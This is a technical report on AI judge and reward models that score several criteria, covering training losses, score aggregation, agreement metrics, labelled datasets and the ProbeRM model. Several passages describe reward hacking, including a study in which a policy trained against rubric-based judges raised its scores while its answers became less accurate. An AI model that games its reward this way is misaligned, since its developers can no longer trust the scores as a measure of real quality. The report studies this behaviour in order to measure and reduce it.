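# Judge models that score several criteria: training them and combining their scores

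## What is a judge that scores several criteria, and what does it mean to combine the scores?

A judge model is an AI model that grades the outputs of other AI systems. It takes a prompt and one or more responses, often with grading instructions, and returns a score, a choice between the responses, or a written verdict. Developers use judge models because human grading is slow and expensive, and because many outputs, such as summaries or medical advice, have no answer key that a program could check them against. A judge that scores several criteria gives a separate grade for each named quality, such as accuracy, clarity and safety. Most uses require a single number or a ranking, so developers need a rule for combining the grades.

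A typical judge of this kind is ProbeRM (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Head ProbeRM*), which reads a prompt and a response and returns five scores between 1 and 5, for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to tone and context. The overall score is the plain average of the five. These scores are analytic grades, in the terms that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapts from educational assessment, because each dimension gets its own mark. A holistic grade is one overall judgement, and an atomic grade answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a medical answer gives the correct dose.

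The most direct use of a judge is evaluation, in which researchers give several systems the same prompts and compare the grades. A developer can also use a judge to choose among answers. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Judges also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained writes responses, the judge scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

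A judge's errors matter most when its scores are used for training. If a judge overrates long answers, an evaluation will rank a few systems wrongly, but a training run will produce a model that writes long answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises the judge's score without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure.

### Scoring one response or comparing two

A pointwise judge scores one response on its own. A pairwise judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pointwise scoring when each candidate needs its own number, and pairwise comparison when relative quality matters more. Pairwise judging can also take more computation. Ten responses need ten pointwise scores, but comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons, as *RewardAnything* (2025) points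 out, and reinforcement learning often samples about ten responses per prompt.

Judges also differ in how they deliver their results. A reward model returns a number directly. Its backbone, a language model, turns the prompt and response into an internal representation, and its head, a small output layer, turns that representation into a score. A generative judge writes its verdict as text, usually with reasons. This distinction is separate from the one between pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison. For example, the generative judge in *IRPM* (2026) reads a single response, writes a critique and then gives a number.

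Written verdicts are easier to inspect but take longer to produce. In a test by Wang and colleagues on 1,000 pairs of responses from educational applications, the larger ProbeRM took 788 seconds, while OpenRubric, a generative judge of similar size, took 3,337. Lambert says that generative judges also tend to score lower than reward models on reward-model benchmarks. But in the ProbeRM comparison, GLM5.3-flash, a general-purpose language model, averaged 67.6% over four benchmarks, higher than every conventional reward model included and just below the larger ProbeRM's 68.1%.

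In this report, a judge that scores several criteria returns a separate score for each one. A prompt can name several criteria without requiring separate scores. A sample pointwise prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge rate a response for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, but return only one integer from 1 to 10. The judge does any combining itself, and nobody can see how.

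### The two basic training losses

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Most reward model training uses one of two losses, which need different labels.

The regression loss needs a labelled score for every criterion. It is the squared distance between the predicted scores s_1, …, s_K and the labelled scores t_1, …, t_K:

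L = (s_1 − t_1)² + … + (s_K − t_K)²

Suppose the labels are 4 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, and the judge predicts 3.5 and 3. The loss is (3.5 − 4)² + (3 − 2)² = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The clarity error is twice as large as the accuracy error and contributes four times as much to the loss.

The Bradley–Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, needs only a record of which response in a pair people preferred. The judge gives each response a score r. The model then sets the probability that people prefer the first response to σ(r_1 − r_2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to the actual choice:

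L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability that the chosen response is preferred is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to about 1.31. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1 because, as Lambert notes, only the difference between scores matters. A Bradley–Terry score of 2 therefore doesn't show by itself whether a response is good or bad.

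The regression loss and the Bradley–Terry loss can rank two judges differently. If two responses have labels 4 and 3, a judge that predicts 3.4 and 3.5 has a small regression loss (0.61), but it puts the responses in the wrong order and has a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.74. A judge that predicts 2 and 1 has a regression loss of 8, but it gets the order right and has a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.31.

Scores and preference labels each have a drawback. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the judge ArmoRM, points out that reducing scores to preferences loses information, because a pair scored 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair scored 2 and 3. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that high-quality scores on many criteria are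 scarce, whereas preference labels are comparatively easy to collect. Many developers use both. ProbeRM's developers first trained the backbone with the Bradley–Terry loss on 95,017 preference pairs. They then froze it and fitted the five heads to scores that two larger language models had given to 18,800 responses, using a variant of the regression loss that penalizes large errors less steeply.

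### From criterion scores to an overall score

The whole procedure fits into a few symbols. For a response y to a prompt x, the judge produces criterion scores s_1, …, s_K, where K is the number of criteria. An aggregation rule g turns them into the overall score:

S = g(s_1, …, s_K)

The simplest common way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, S = w_1 s_1 + … + w_K s_K, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives as the basic form of a reward built from explicit criteria. ProbeRM sets all five weights to 1/5, so scores of 4, 5, 3, 4 and 4 give an overall score of 4. To rank two responses, one compares their values of S. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats the criteria and the rule for combining scores as separate choices, and its experiments change the rule while keeping the criteria fixed.

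Several objectives can meet at three different points in the life of a judge, and a "weight" means something different at each.

- **In the training loss.** Zhang and colleagues add a Bradley–Terry term and a regression term and minimise the sum. Weights on such terms influence what the judge learns, and they play no part once training is over.
- **In the score of one response.** Here the weights belong to g, and they decide which of two responses comes out ahead.
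- **Over many responses.** To rank whole systems, an evaluator has to combine scores across prompts as well as across criteria.

In the last case, the result can depend on whether the scores are combined before or after averaging. Suppose the combined score is the lower of two criterion scores. System A earns (5, 1) on one prompt and (1, 5) on another, while system B earns (2, 2) on both. Combining the scores for each response and then averaging gives 1 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks higher. Averaging each criterion first and then combining gives 3 for A and 2 for B, so A ranks higher. A weighted sum gives the same result in either order.

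### Measuring agreement with people

The usual test of a judge is whether its results match human judgement, and researchers measure the match in several ways.

Preference accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the judge ranks the response people preferred above the other. Random guessing gives 50% on pairs. Most of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, requires the correct response to beat three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25%. Accuracy also depends on how a benchmark counts ties. On the educational pairs in the ProbeRM study, ties, refusals and unreadable verdicts all count as errors, which presumably explains why one small generative judge scored 16.1%.

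Rank correlation measures how similarly the judge and people order a list of items. Spearman's version, for n items without ties, is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If people rank four responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge swaps the first two, then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A judge can rank systems in much the same order as people do and still grade individual responses poorly. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites work on conversational systems in which the system-level correlation was a perfect 1 while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric.

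Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same label, corrected for chance. The formula is κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge and a person each pass 90 of 100 responses and agree on 86. Chance alone would produce an agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is only 0.04/0.18 ≈ 0.22. For graded scales, weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

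Kappa also detects when a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low, which correlation misses. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical judge that marks everything 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45. How serious this fault is depends on how the judge is used. A uniformly harsh judge still picks the right response from a pair, but it would fail answers that deserved to pass.

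When raters score several criteria, a single kappa pooled across them can overstate how well the raters agree. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.59 between human annotators across all criteria, which is higher than the mean of the kappas for the individual criteria. If all raters give high marks for clarity and low marks for depth, that shared pattern raises the pooled kappa even when they disagree about which responses are clearer.

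All of these measures are limited by the fact that people disagree with one another. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind two widely used preference datasets. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, with weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389. Most of the divergence came from things such as length, format and unclear prompts. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of the divergent cases examined. More careful annotation would not remove most of this disagreement, since much of it is a matter of taste. People agree far more on tasks with a reference answer, and annotators on such a task in *Judge's Verdict* reached an average kappa of 0.801.

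A judge's reported accuracy depends heavily on whose verdict serves as the reference. Suppose that in every pair 70% of people prefer the same response. Two people drawn at random then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 70% of the time, and no judge can do better against single labels. Against the majority vote of a large panel, the same judge would score close to 100%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which had people compare the persuasiveness of arguments, two annotators agreed 56% of the time, while the judge matched the majority 72% of the time. This does not make the judge more discerning than a person, because a majority vote is a steadier target than one person's choice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) mentions a larger gap, with one judge agreeing with at least one expert in 83% of cases and with the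 majority of experts in 51%.

### The case for splitting the grade

Advocates of separate criteria make several promises, which are best read as claims to test.

The most common reason to score several criteria is to diagnose why a response got the score it did. A fluent but inaccurate answer and a correct but incomplete one can receive the same single score for different reasons, and criterion scores should show which is which. The ArmoRM paper (Wang et al.) gives the example of a judge whose high score for a response comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. Anyone who saw that breakdown would spot the bias toward length. But the breakdown is informative only if the helpfulness score tracks helpfulness. Human raters are prone to the halo effect, in which a general impression pulls the separate scores together, and a judge trained on such ratings could produce criterion scores that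 all reflect the same general impression.

Another advantage is that developers can adjust the priorities. In the same example, a developer could put all the weight on helpfulness, or give safety more weight for risky prompts than for mathematics. But the weights alone do not determine each criterion's influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence on the expected overall score is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for responses that meet the criterion and for those that do not. If that gap is 4 points for one criterion and 1 point for another, equal weights give the first criterion four times the influence.

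Zhang and colleagues, who propose joint training, argue that scoring several criteria makes reward hacking harder because fooling a judge on every criterion at once is harder. Their first experiment gave mixed support. They averaged the scores of a single-score judge and a separately trained multi-criteria judge, and tracked quality with a larger reference model. Quality rose steadily during reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n sampling the combination did worse than the single-score judge alone, which they attribute to the weakness of the multi-criteria judge. A weighted sum can also undermine this defense because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out, a response can miss a critical criterion and win back the lost reward on easier ones.

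In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical and scientific questions, with rewards from a judge that checked each response against a list of criteria. Three stronger judges reviewed the credits it awarded. When a weak judge gave the rewards in the medical training, the share of newly earned credits that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Even after training with the strong judge, however, the reviewers rated the trained model above the original only when they graded with the criteria, and below it when they graded without them. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the criteria, which mostly rewarded the presence of content, so a longer response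 with more claims could earn more credit even as its accuracy fell.

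## How does a model learn to output one score per criterion?

A judge can learn to score five criteria only from examples labeled for those criteria, so people or another AI model must first grade thousands of responses on each criterion.

### Human ratings

Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few large datasets in which people did this grading. It contains 21,362 responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts, rated from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three of about 1,000 annotators in the United States rated each response, and two more did so when the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The developers kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped any prompt on which the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. They discarded about half of all annotations over the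 whole project.

The table gives the agreement between annotators (quadratic weighted kappa), the spread of the ratings, and each attribute's Pearson correlation with helpfulness. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Attribute | Kappa at first | Final kappa | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
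| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.060 |

Clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable annotators produced most of the improvement. The last step, from 0.71 to 0.79 for helpfulness, is partly a selection effect, because dropping the prompts on which people disagree leaves a set with higher agreement. The developers filtered on helpfulness alone, and the kappa for complexity went up by only 0.01.

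Kappa is low for coherence because the responses differed much less in coherence than in helpfulness, while annotators agreed about as closely on both. Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between two annotators' ratings to the average squared gap expected by chance. The chance gap is about twice the variance of the ratings, or about 3.2 for helpfulness and 0.84 for coherence. The kappas then imply actual squared gaps of roughly 0.67 and 0.48. These figures are rough because they treat the published spread as the spread of individual ratings. Coherence ratings averaged 3.64 out of 4, and a judge trained on them has little variation to learn from.

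The correctness and helpfulness labels are close to duplicates. Their correlation is 0.943, which means that correctness alone accounts for about 89% of the variance in helpfulness (0.943² ≈ 0.89).

These correlations depend on which responses people rated. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the predecessor dataset, whose responses all came from a single weaker model. In that dataset, the correlation with helpfulness was 0.85 for correctness, 0.63 for coherence and 0.26 for verbosity. As models stopped writing incoherent answers, coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness and correctness became a stronger one.

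Having several annotators rate each response probably helps. The older dataset had more responses (37,120) but only one annotator for each. When Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model on each dataset, it scored 66.1% with the older one and 88.8% with the newer one on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The prompts and responses had changed too, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the extra annotators.

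### Labels from AI teachers

Many developers have a stronger AI model write the labels instead. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 read four responses to a prompt and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, one aspect at a time, using a description of every level. For instruction following, 1 means the response doesn't align with the request, 3 means it meets only the goal or only the restrictions, or meets both with slight deviations, and 5 means it meets all requirements. The dataset also includes an overall score. It holds about 240,000 rated responses, more than ten times as many as HelpSteer2.

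Zhang and colleagues got better results from training a small backbone, gemma-2b-it, on HelpSteer2's roughly 20,000 human-labelled responses than on all 240,000 AI-labelled responses in UltraFeedback. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human versus AI labels. They also warn that a judge can inherit biases from the model that labelled its training data and pass them on to any model trained on its scores. The original HelpSteer's developers also had a legal concern, because OpenAI's terms forbade using GPT-4's output to develop competing models.

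One response to teacher bias is to use several teachers. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to compare about 11,000 pairs of conversations. Each teacher answered "A", "B" or "Fair" (a tie) for overall quality and for each of ten dimensions, such as accuracy, relevance, creativity and safety. To limit bias toward whichever conversation came first, Tang and colleagues swapped the order and kept only the pairs on which all five teachers gave consistent answers.

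Their judge, MTDEval, learns how far to trust each teacher while it learns to score. It gives conversations A and B the scores f(A) and f(B), and the probability that B is truly better is

P = Φ((f(B) − f(A))/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one in the Bradley–Terry loss. Each teacher has two reliability values: α, the chance that it picks B when B is better, and β, the chance that it picks A when A is better. Training adjusts the scores and the reliabilities together so that the teachers' actual answers become as probable as possible, and it skips ties.

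Suppose P is 0.5, one teacher with α = β = 0.9 picks B, and two teachers with α = β = 0.6 pick A. The probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if B is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if A is better. The odds are therefore four to one for B, although a majority vote would choose A.

Tang and colleagues tested MTDEval on 300 pairs that five human experts had labelled on every dimension. Averaged over the ten dimensions, it agreed with the experts' majority 72.9% of the time, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, one of its teacher models. MTDEval did much better than GPT-4o on conversationality (79.0% to 58.7%) and creativity (74.7% to 67.7%), but much worse on accuracy (72.3% to 85.7%) and relevance (67.7% to 85.7%). Tang and colleagues trained separate models for overall quality and for the dimensions, so MTDEval doesn't derive its overall verdict from the ten dimension scores.

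### One representation, several heads

Once the labels exist, the usual architecture is simple. The backbone reads the prompt and response and produces a vector h, a list of several thousand numbers, usually taken from the final layer at the last token. Each criterion has its own linear head, which multiplies h by a list of weights and adds a constant:

s_k = w_k · h + b_k

The training loss is the sum of the squared errors on the K scores. The HelpSteer2 judges use exactly this setup, with five heads on the end-of-response token. Extra heads add almost no computation, because the backbone accounts for nearly all of it and runs only once per response.

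Regression labels tie the scores to a fixed scale, which makes them comparable across prompts. Wang and colleagues point out that if a model learns only from preferences, a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than one that scores 2 on another.

Whether the criteria affect one another in training depends on which weights the developers train. If they freeze the backbone, h is fixed and each head's error depends only on that head's own weights, so minimizing the sum is the same as solving K separate problems. A badly labelled criterion then can't make the scores for the others worse. For ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues froze the backbone, saved the vectors and fitted all 19 outputs with ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

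If the backbone also trains, every criterion pulls on the same representation. Criterion k changes h in proportion to

2(s_k − t_k) w_k

and the updates add up. A criterion with large errors moves the backbone more than one with small errors, whatever its importance to users.

### Which criterion dominates

The size of the errors depends first on the scale of the labels. Suppose accuracy labels run from 1 to 10, clarity labels run from 1 to 5, and the judge misses each by a tenth of its range. The errors are 0.9 and 0.4 points, and the squared errors are 0.81 and 0.16, so accuracy contributes about five times as much to the loss. Developers therefore convert all labels to one range. Wang and colleagues mapped ArmoRM's labels to a range from 0 to 1, and the HelpSteer team put nine attributes from two datasets on a scale from 0 to 4.

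A common range does not fully balance the criteria, because some labels use more of the range than others. A judge that predicted the average rating for every HelpSteer2 response would have a mean squared error equal to the variance of each attribute: about 1.61 for helpfulness, 1.61 for correctness, 0.42 for coherence, 0.49 for complexity and 0.57 for verbosity. Helpfulness and correctness make up more than two thirds of that total. Since their labels are nearly the same, the backbone receives two large gradients in almost the same direction. If developers use the total validation loss to decide when to stop training, that decision also gives these two attributes the most weight.

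Dividing each squared error by the attribute's variance would even this out, but it would also raise the weight of coherence nearly fourfold relative to helpfulness. Disagreement between annotators, which no judge can predict, accounts for a larger share of the variation in coherence ratings than in helpfulness ratings. Random disagreement doesn't shift the best prediction under squared error, but it makes individual training steps less reliable, and it accounts for a growing share of the remaining loss as the judge learns the predictable part.

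Annotators' ratings sometimes split between low and high instead of scattering randomly around a true value. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined a release of HelpSteer2 that keeps the repeated ratings. On helpfulness, annotators were at least 2 points apart on 43% of responses, and 24% of responses had both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness were nearly the same. If half the annotators give a response 0 and the other half give it 4, predicting 2 minimizes squared error, even though nobody gave that rating.

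An alternative called DRM replaces the linear heads with a small network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a set of scores. Running it 32 times for one response gives 32 sets of scores, which can cluster around more than one value. DRM produced such clusters for 63% of responses that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings were within a point of each other, so the clusters are only a rough sign of disagreement between annotators.

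DRM used the same training data and backbone as ArmoRM and averaged 66.2% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for ArmoRM. Wang, He and colleagues attribute the gain to the new head, but DRM also takes a plain mean over the 19 attributes, while ArmoRM uses a gating network. More than half of the gain comes from a single benchmark.

### When datasets rate different criteria

No single dataset covers every criterion, so developers merge several, and most responses in the merged data lack labels for most criteria. ArmoRM's training data combines eight datasets. A response from HelpSteer has five labels, a response from the safety dataset BeaverTails has one (safe or unsafe), and neither has a label for code readability. Filling the gaps with zeros would train the judge to give responses very low scores on criteria for which they were never labelled.

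The solution is a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which labels exist. With m_k = 1 for a label that is present and 0 for one that is missing, the loss for one response is

L = (m_1(s_1 − t_1)² + … + m_K(s_K − t_K)²) / (m_1 + … + m_K)

A missing label adds nothing to the loss, so the response doesn't train the head for that criterion. Suppose a response has labels only for helpfulness (0.75) and verbosity (0.5), and the judge predicts 0.65 and 0.7. The loss is (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025, whatever the other 17 heads predict. DRM's loss also divides by the number of labels present, but its squared errors measure how well the network predicts the added noise.

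Dividing each response's loss by its number of labels changes the balance between datasets. By the dataset sizes Wang and colleagues list for ArmoRM, UltraFeedback supplies about 64% of all labels and BeaverTails under 2%. Those are also their shares of the error terms if the loss adds up the errors. If the loss divides by the number of labels, every response counts equally, and the shares become about 41% and 5%. This matters for DRM, whose attributes share one trainable network, but not for ArmoRM's 19 linear heads, because each one is a separate regression.

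When datasets are merged, two labels with the same name may not measure the same criterion. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both include helpfulness ratings, but HelpSteer's came from human annotators and UltraFeedback's came from GPT-4, under different instructions. ArmoRM's developers kept the two ratings as separate outputs, which is one reason the model has 19 outputs.

Even with a mask, a head gets no training on kinds of responses that have no labels for its criterion. The code-readability head trains only on answers to programming questions, but at test time it scores every response, including poems and medical advice. The training labels give no evidence of what its scores mean for responses outside programming.

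### Multi-Head ProbeRM from start to finish

The November 2026 judge Multi-Head ProbeRM avoids missing labels by having AI teachers grade every training response on the same five criteria. To choose the criteria, Wang and colleagues took 70 pairs of responses with human preference labels and asked GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, to propose grading rules for each pair. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then ranked the two responses by those rules without seeing which one people had preferred. If Qwen3-8B chose the wrong response, GPT-6.1-Sol revised the rules and tried again, up to ten times. This produced 68 working sets of rules. The developers removed sets that added little new, leaving 29, and GPT-6.1-Sol rewrote these as 25 general rules, five each for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity.

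The first training stage uses preference pairs to turn a Qwen3 language model with 4 or 8 billion parameters into a single-score reward model. The developers use LoRA, which trains small added matrices without changing the original weights, and then freeze all the weights, including the added ones.

For the second stage, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash each graded every response on each criterion with a whole number from 1 to 5. The target is the average of the two grades, so a 4 and a 5 become 4.5. The developers set aside 600 of the 10,000 graded pairs for validation and trained on the rest.

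The heads draw on more of the backbone than the last token of the last layer. From each of six layers, the developers take the state at the end of the response and the average state over all its tokens. Joined together and put on a common scale, these form a vector z of 49,152 numbers for the larger model. Each head is a bounded linear probe:

s_k = 1 + 4σ(w_k · z + b_k)

The score therefore stays between 1 and 5. A weighted sum of 0 gives a score of 3, a sum of 1 gives about 3.9, and a sum of 3 gives about 4.8.

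The loss is Smooth L1, which in its standard form equals e²/2 when the error e is smaller than 1 point and |e| − 1/2 when it is larger. An error of 2 points gives a loss of 1.5 instead of the 2 given by e²/2, so a few unusual grades have less influence. Each head has its own learning rate and stopping point, chosen on the validation responses. No criterion can dominate the others during training. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the five scores.

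The table shows the benchmark results in percent. In JudgeBench, the judge picks the correct one of two answers to knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding problems. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects small differences in content when length and formatting change. Professional teachers chose between the responses in the educational pairs, so these pairs are the most direct test of human preference among the benchmarks.

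| Judge | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Educational pairs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeRM, 8B | 69.5 | 65.3 | 73.0 | 64.4 | 68.1 |
| ProbeRM, 4B | 68.2 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 61.5 | 66.0 |
| GLM5.3-flash | 68.8 | 61.6 | 79.9 | 60.1 | 67.6 |
| Skywork, 8B | 71.5 | 60.8 | 70.0 | 56.5 | 64.7 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 65.4 | 53.4 | 67.6 | 53.6 | 60.0 |

ProbeRM's clearest lead is on the educational pairs. With 1,000 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller ProbeRM's lead over GLM5.3-flash could be chance, but the larger one's 4.3-point lead is less likely to be. Skywork, a single-score reward model, still beats ProbeRM on RewardBench 2.

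ProbeRM is about as fast as a single-score model. The 8B version took 1,997 seconds to run all four benchmarks, compared with 1,626 to 1,806 seconds for the four conventional reward models in the timing test. The 4B version took 1,351 seconds. AutoRubric, which has a generative judge apply written criteria, took 41,233 seconds with the 8B model. ProbeRM's speed advantage over generative judges varies widely by task. OpenRubric took 30 times as long as ProbeRM on RM-Bench but only about four times as long on the educational pairs.

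### How much the separate heads contribute

Wang and colleagues also tested versions of ProbeRM with parts removed. Each figure is a mean over the four benchmarks.

| Version | 4B | 8B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted backbone, five heads (full ProbeRM) | 66.02 | 68.06 | 67.04 |
| Adapted backbone, one head | 65.85 | 66.98 | 66.42 |
| Unadapted backbone, five heads | 64.68 | 66.00 | 65.34 |
| Adapted single-score model from the first stage | 61.25 | 62.46 | 61.86 |

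The full version beats the first-stage model by 5.2 points, but separate scoring is not the only difference between them. The first-stage model was not trained on the teachers' grades and lacks the features from six layers. The one-head version adds both but predicts only the average of the five grades, and it recovers 4.6 of the 5.2 points. Splitting the output into five heads adds the remaining 0.6, nearly all of it in the 8B model.

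Even that small gain may have little to do with separate criteria. In ordinary least-squares regression, the fitted weights are a linear function of the labels, so fitting five linear heads and averaging them gives exactly the same head as fitting the average label directly. ProbeRM isn't quite linear, because it bounds the scores, softens the penalty for large errors and tunes each head separately. Those differences, or chance, must explain the gain. When the overall score is a plain mean, splitting the grade mainly helps with diagnosis, and there is little reason to expect it to improve rankings.

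Most of the improvement seems to come from the teachers. Five heads on an unadapted backbone, trained on grades for 9,400 pairs, beat the first-stage model by 3.5 points, although that model had learned from ten times as many preference pairs. The richer features contribute less. Using only the last layer lowers the full version's result by 0.5 points, and so does dropping the average over tokens. Wang and colleagues didn't test removing both, so the exact shares due to the teachers and the features are unknown.

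The same confound affects the comparisons with other judges. Skywork and ArmoRM use older backbones and different training data, and neither was trained on GPT-6.1-Sol's grades. ProbeRM's lead over them therefore doesn't show that five heads are better than one, or that a plain mean is better than ArmoRM's learned weights. The benchmark table also omits the two teachers, so it is unclear how far ProbeRM falls short of the models it imitates. The speed comparisons avoid this confound because running time doesn't depend on where the labels came from.

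### Damaging one quality at a time

To test whether each head responds to its own criterion, Wang and colleagues took 200 good responses and had DeepSeek-4.1-flash make five damaged versions of each, one for every criterion. Human reviewers corrected the edits so that each version was worse mainly in the intended way. The 4B ProbeRM then scored the original and damaged responses. The table shows how many points each head's average score fell.

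| Damaged quality | Accuracy head | Compliance head | Clarity head | Coverage head | Fidelity head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **0.15** | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Compliance | 0.33 | **0.63** | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.86 | **0.93** | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Coverage | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | **0.14** | 0.08 |
| Fidelity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | **0.17** |

In every row, the score from the head for the damaged quality falls the most. It falls in 88% of cases for accuracy, 87.5% for coverage, 95.5% for compliance, and 100% for clarity and fidelity. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads distinguish between the criteria. A second analysis supports this conclusion. They removed the part of each criterion's scores that the other four criteria predict, did the same for the teachers' grades, and compared what was left. Each head still matched its own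 criterion best, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.79. However, these correlations only measure agreement with the AI teachers, because the study has no human ratings of the individual criteria.

The columns give less reason to trust the judge for diagnosis, where someone sees a low score and has to infer the fault. Every head's score falls most when clarity is damaged. The accuracy score drops by 0.63 points for an unclear response and by only 0.15 for an inaccurate one, so a low accuracy score could easily mean that a correct answer is badly written. Damage to clarity also lowers the compliance score by 0.86, almost as much as it lowers the clarity score.

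Part of this spill may be legitimate, because the rules for compliance cover structure and formatting, which also appear under clarity, and a muddled answer may fail to follow instructions. The clarity edits may also have been more drastic than the accuracy edits, since the study did not match them for severity. For example, introducing one wrong date into a long answer barely changes the text, even if the error matters to the reader.

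This spillover also affects the overall score. The accuracy edits lowered a response's average score across the five heads by 0.10 points, and the clarity edits lowered it by 0.73. ProbeRM weights all five criteria equally, but in this test a loss of clarity lowered the overall score about seven times as much as a loss of accuracy.

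## How are judges that write out their verdicts trained to apply many criteria?

ProbeRM can score only the five criteria it has heads for. To add a sixth, its developers would need thousands of new labels and another head. A generative judge takes its criteria as text in the prompt, so a user can add one by writing a sentence. Whether the judge applies the new criterion properly depends on its training.

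### Written feedback followed by a score

In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to grade a response on one criterion at a time. The prompt contains the instruction, the response, a description of the criterion with the meaning of each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that deserves a 5. The judge writes feedback and then a score.

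The researchers wrote 50 criteria, and GPT-4 expanded them into 1,000, some as specific as whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each criterion and five responses to each instruction, one for each score, with matching feedback. The score in each of the 100,000 training examples was therefore chosen before GPT-4 wrote the response, rather than given as a grade afterwards.

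The judge is trained with the usual language-model loss, which sums −log p over the words of the target text, where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct next word. Unlike the regression loss, this loss mostly trains the wording of the feedback, because the score is only one of perhaps a hundred terms. It also ignores how far off a wrong score is, which the regression loss does not. If the correct score is 5 and the judge gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss for that term is 0.51, whether the judge puts the remaining 0.4 on 4 or on 1.

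Prometheus seemed to handle new criteria well. On 50 criteria absent from its training data, the 13B model's scores correlated at 0.860 with the intended scores, compared with 0.861 on criteria it had seen in training. Without this training, the model reached 0.450, and a version trained on only 12 broad criteria reached 0.454.

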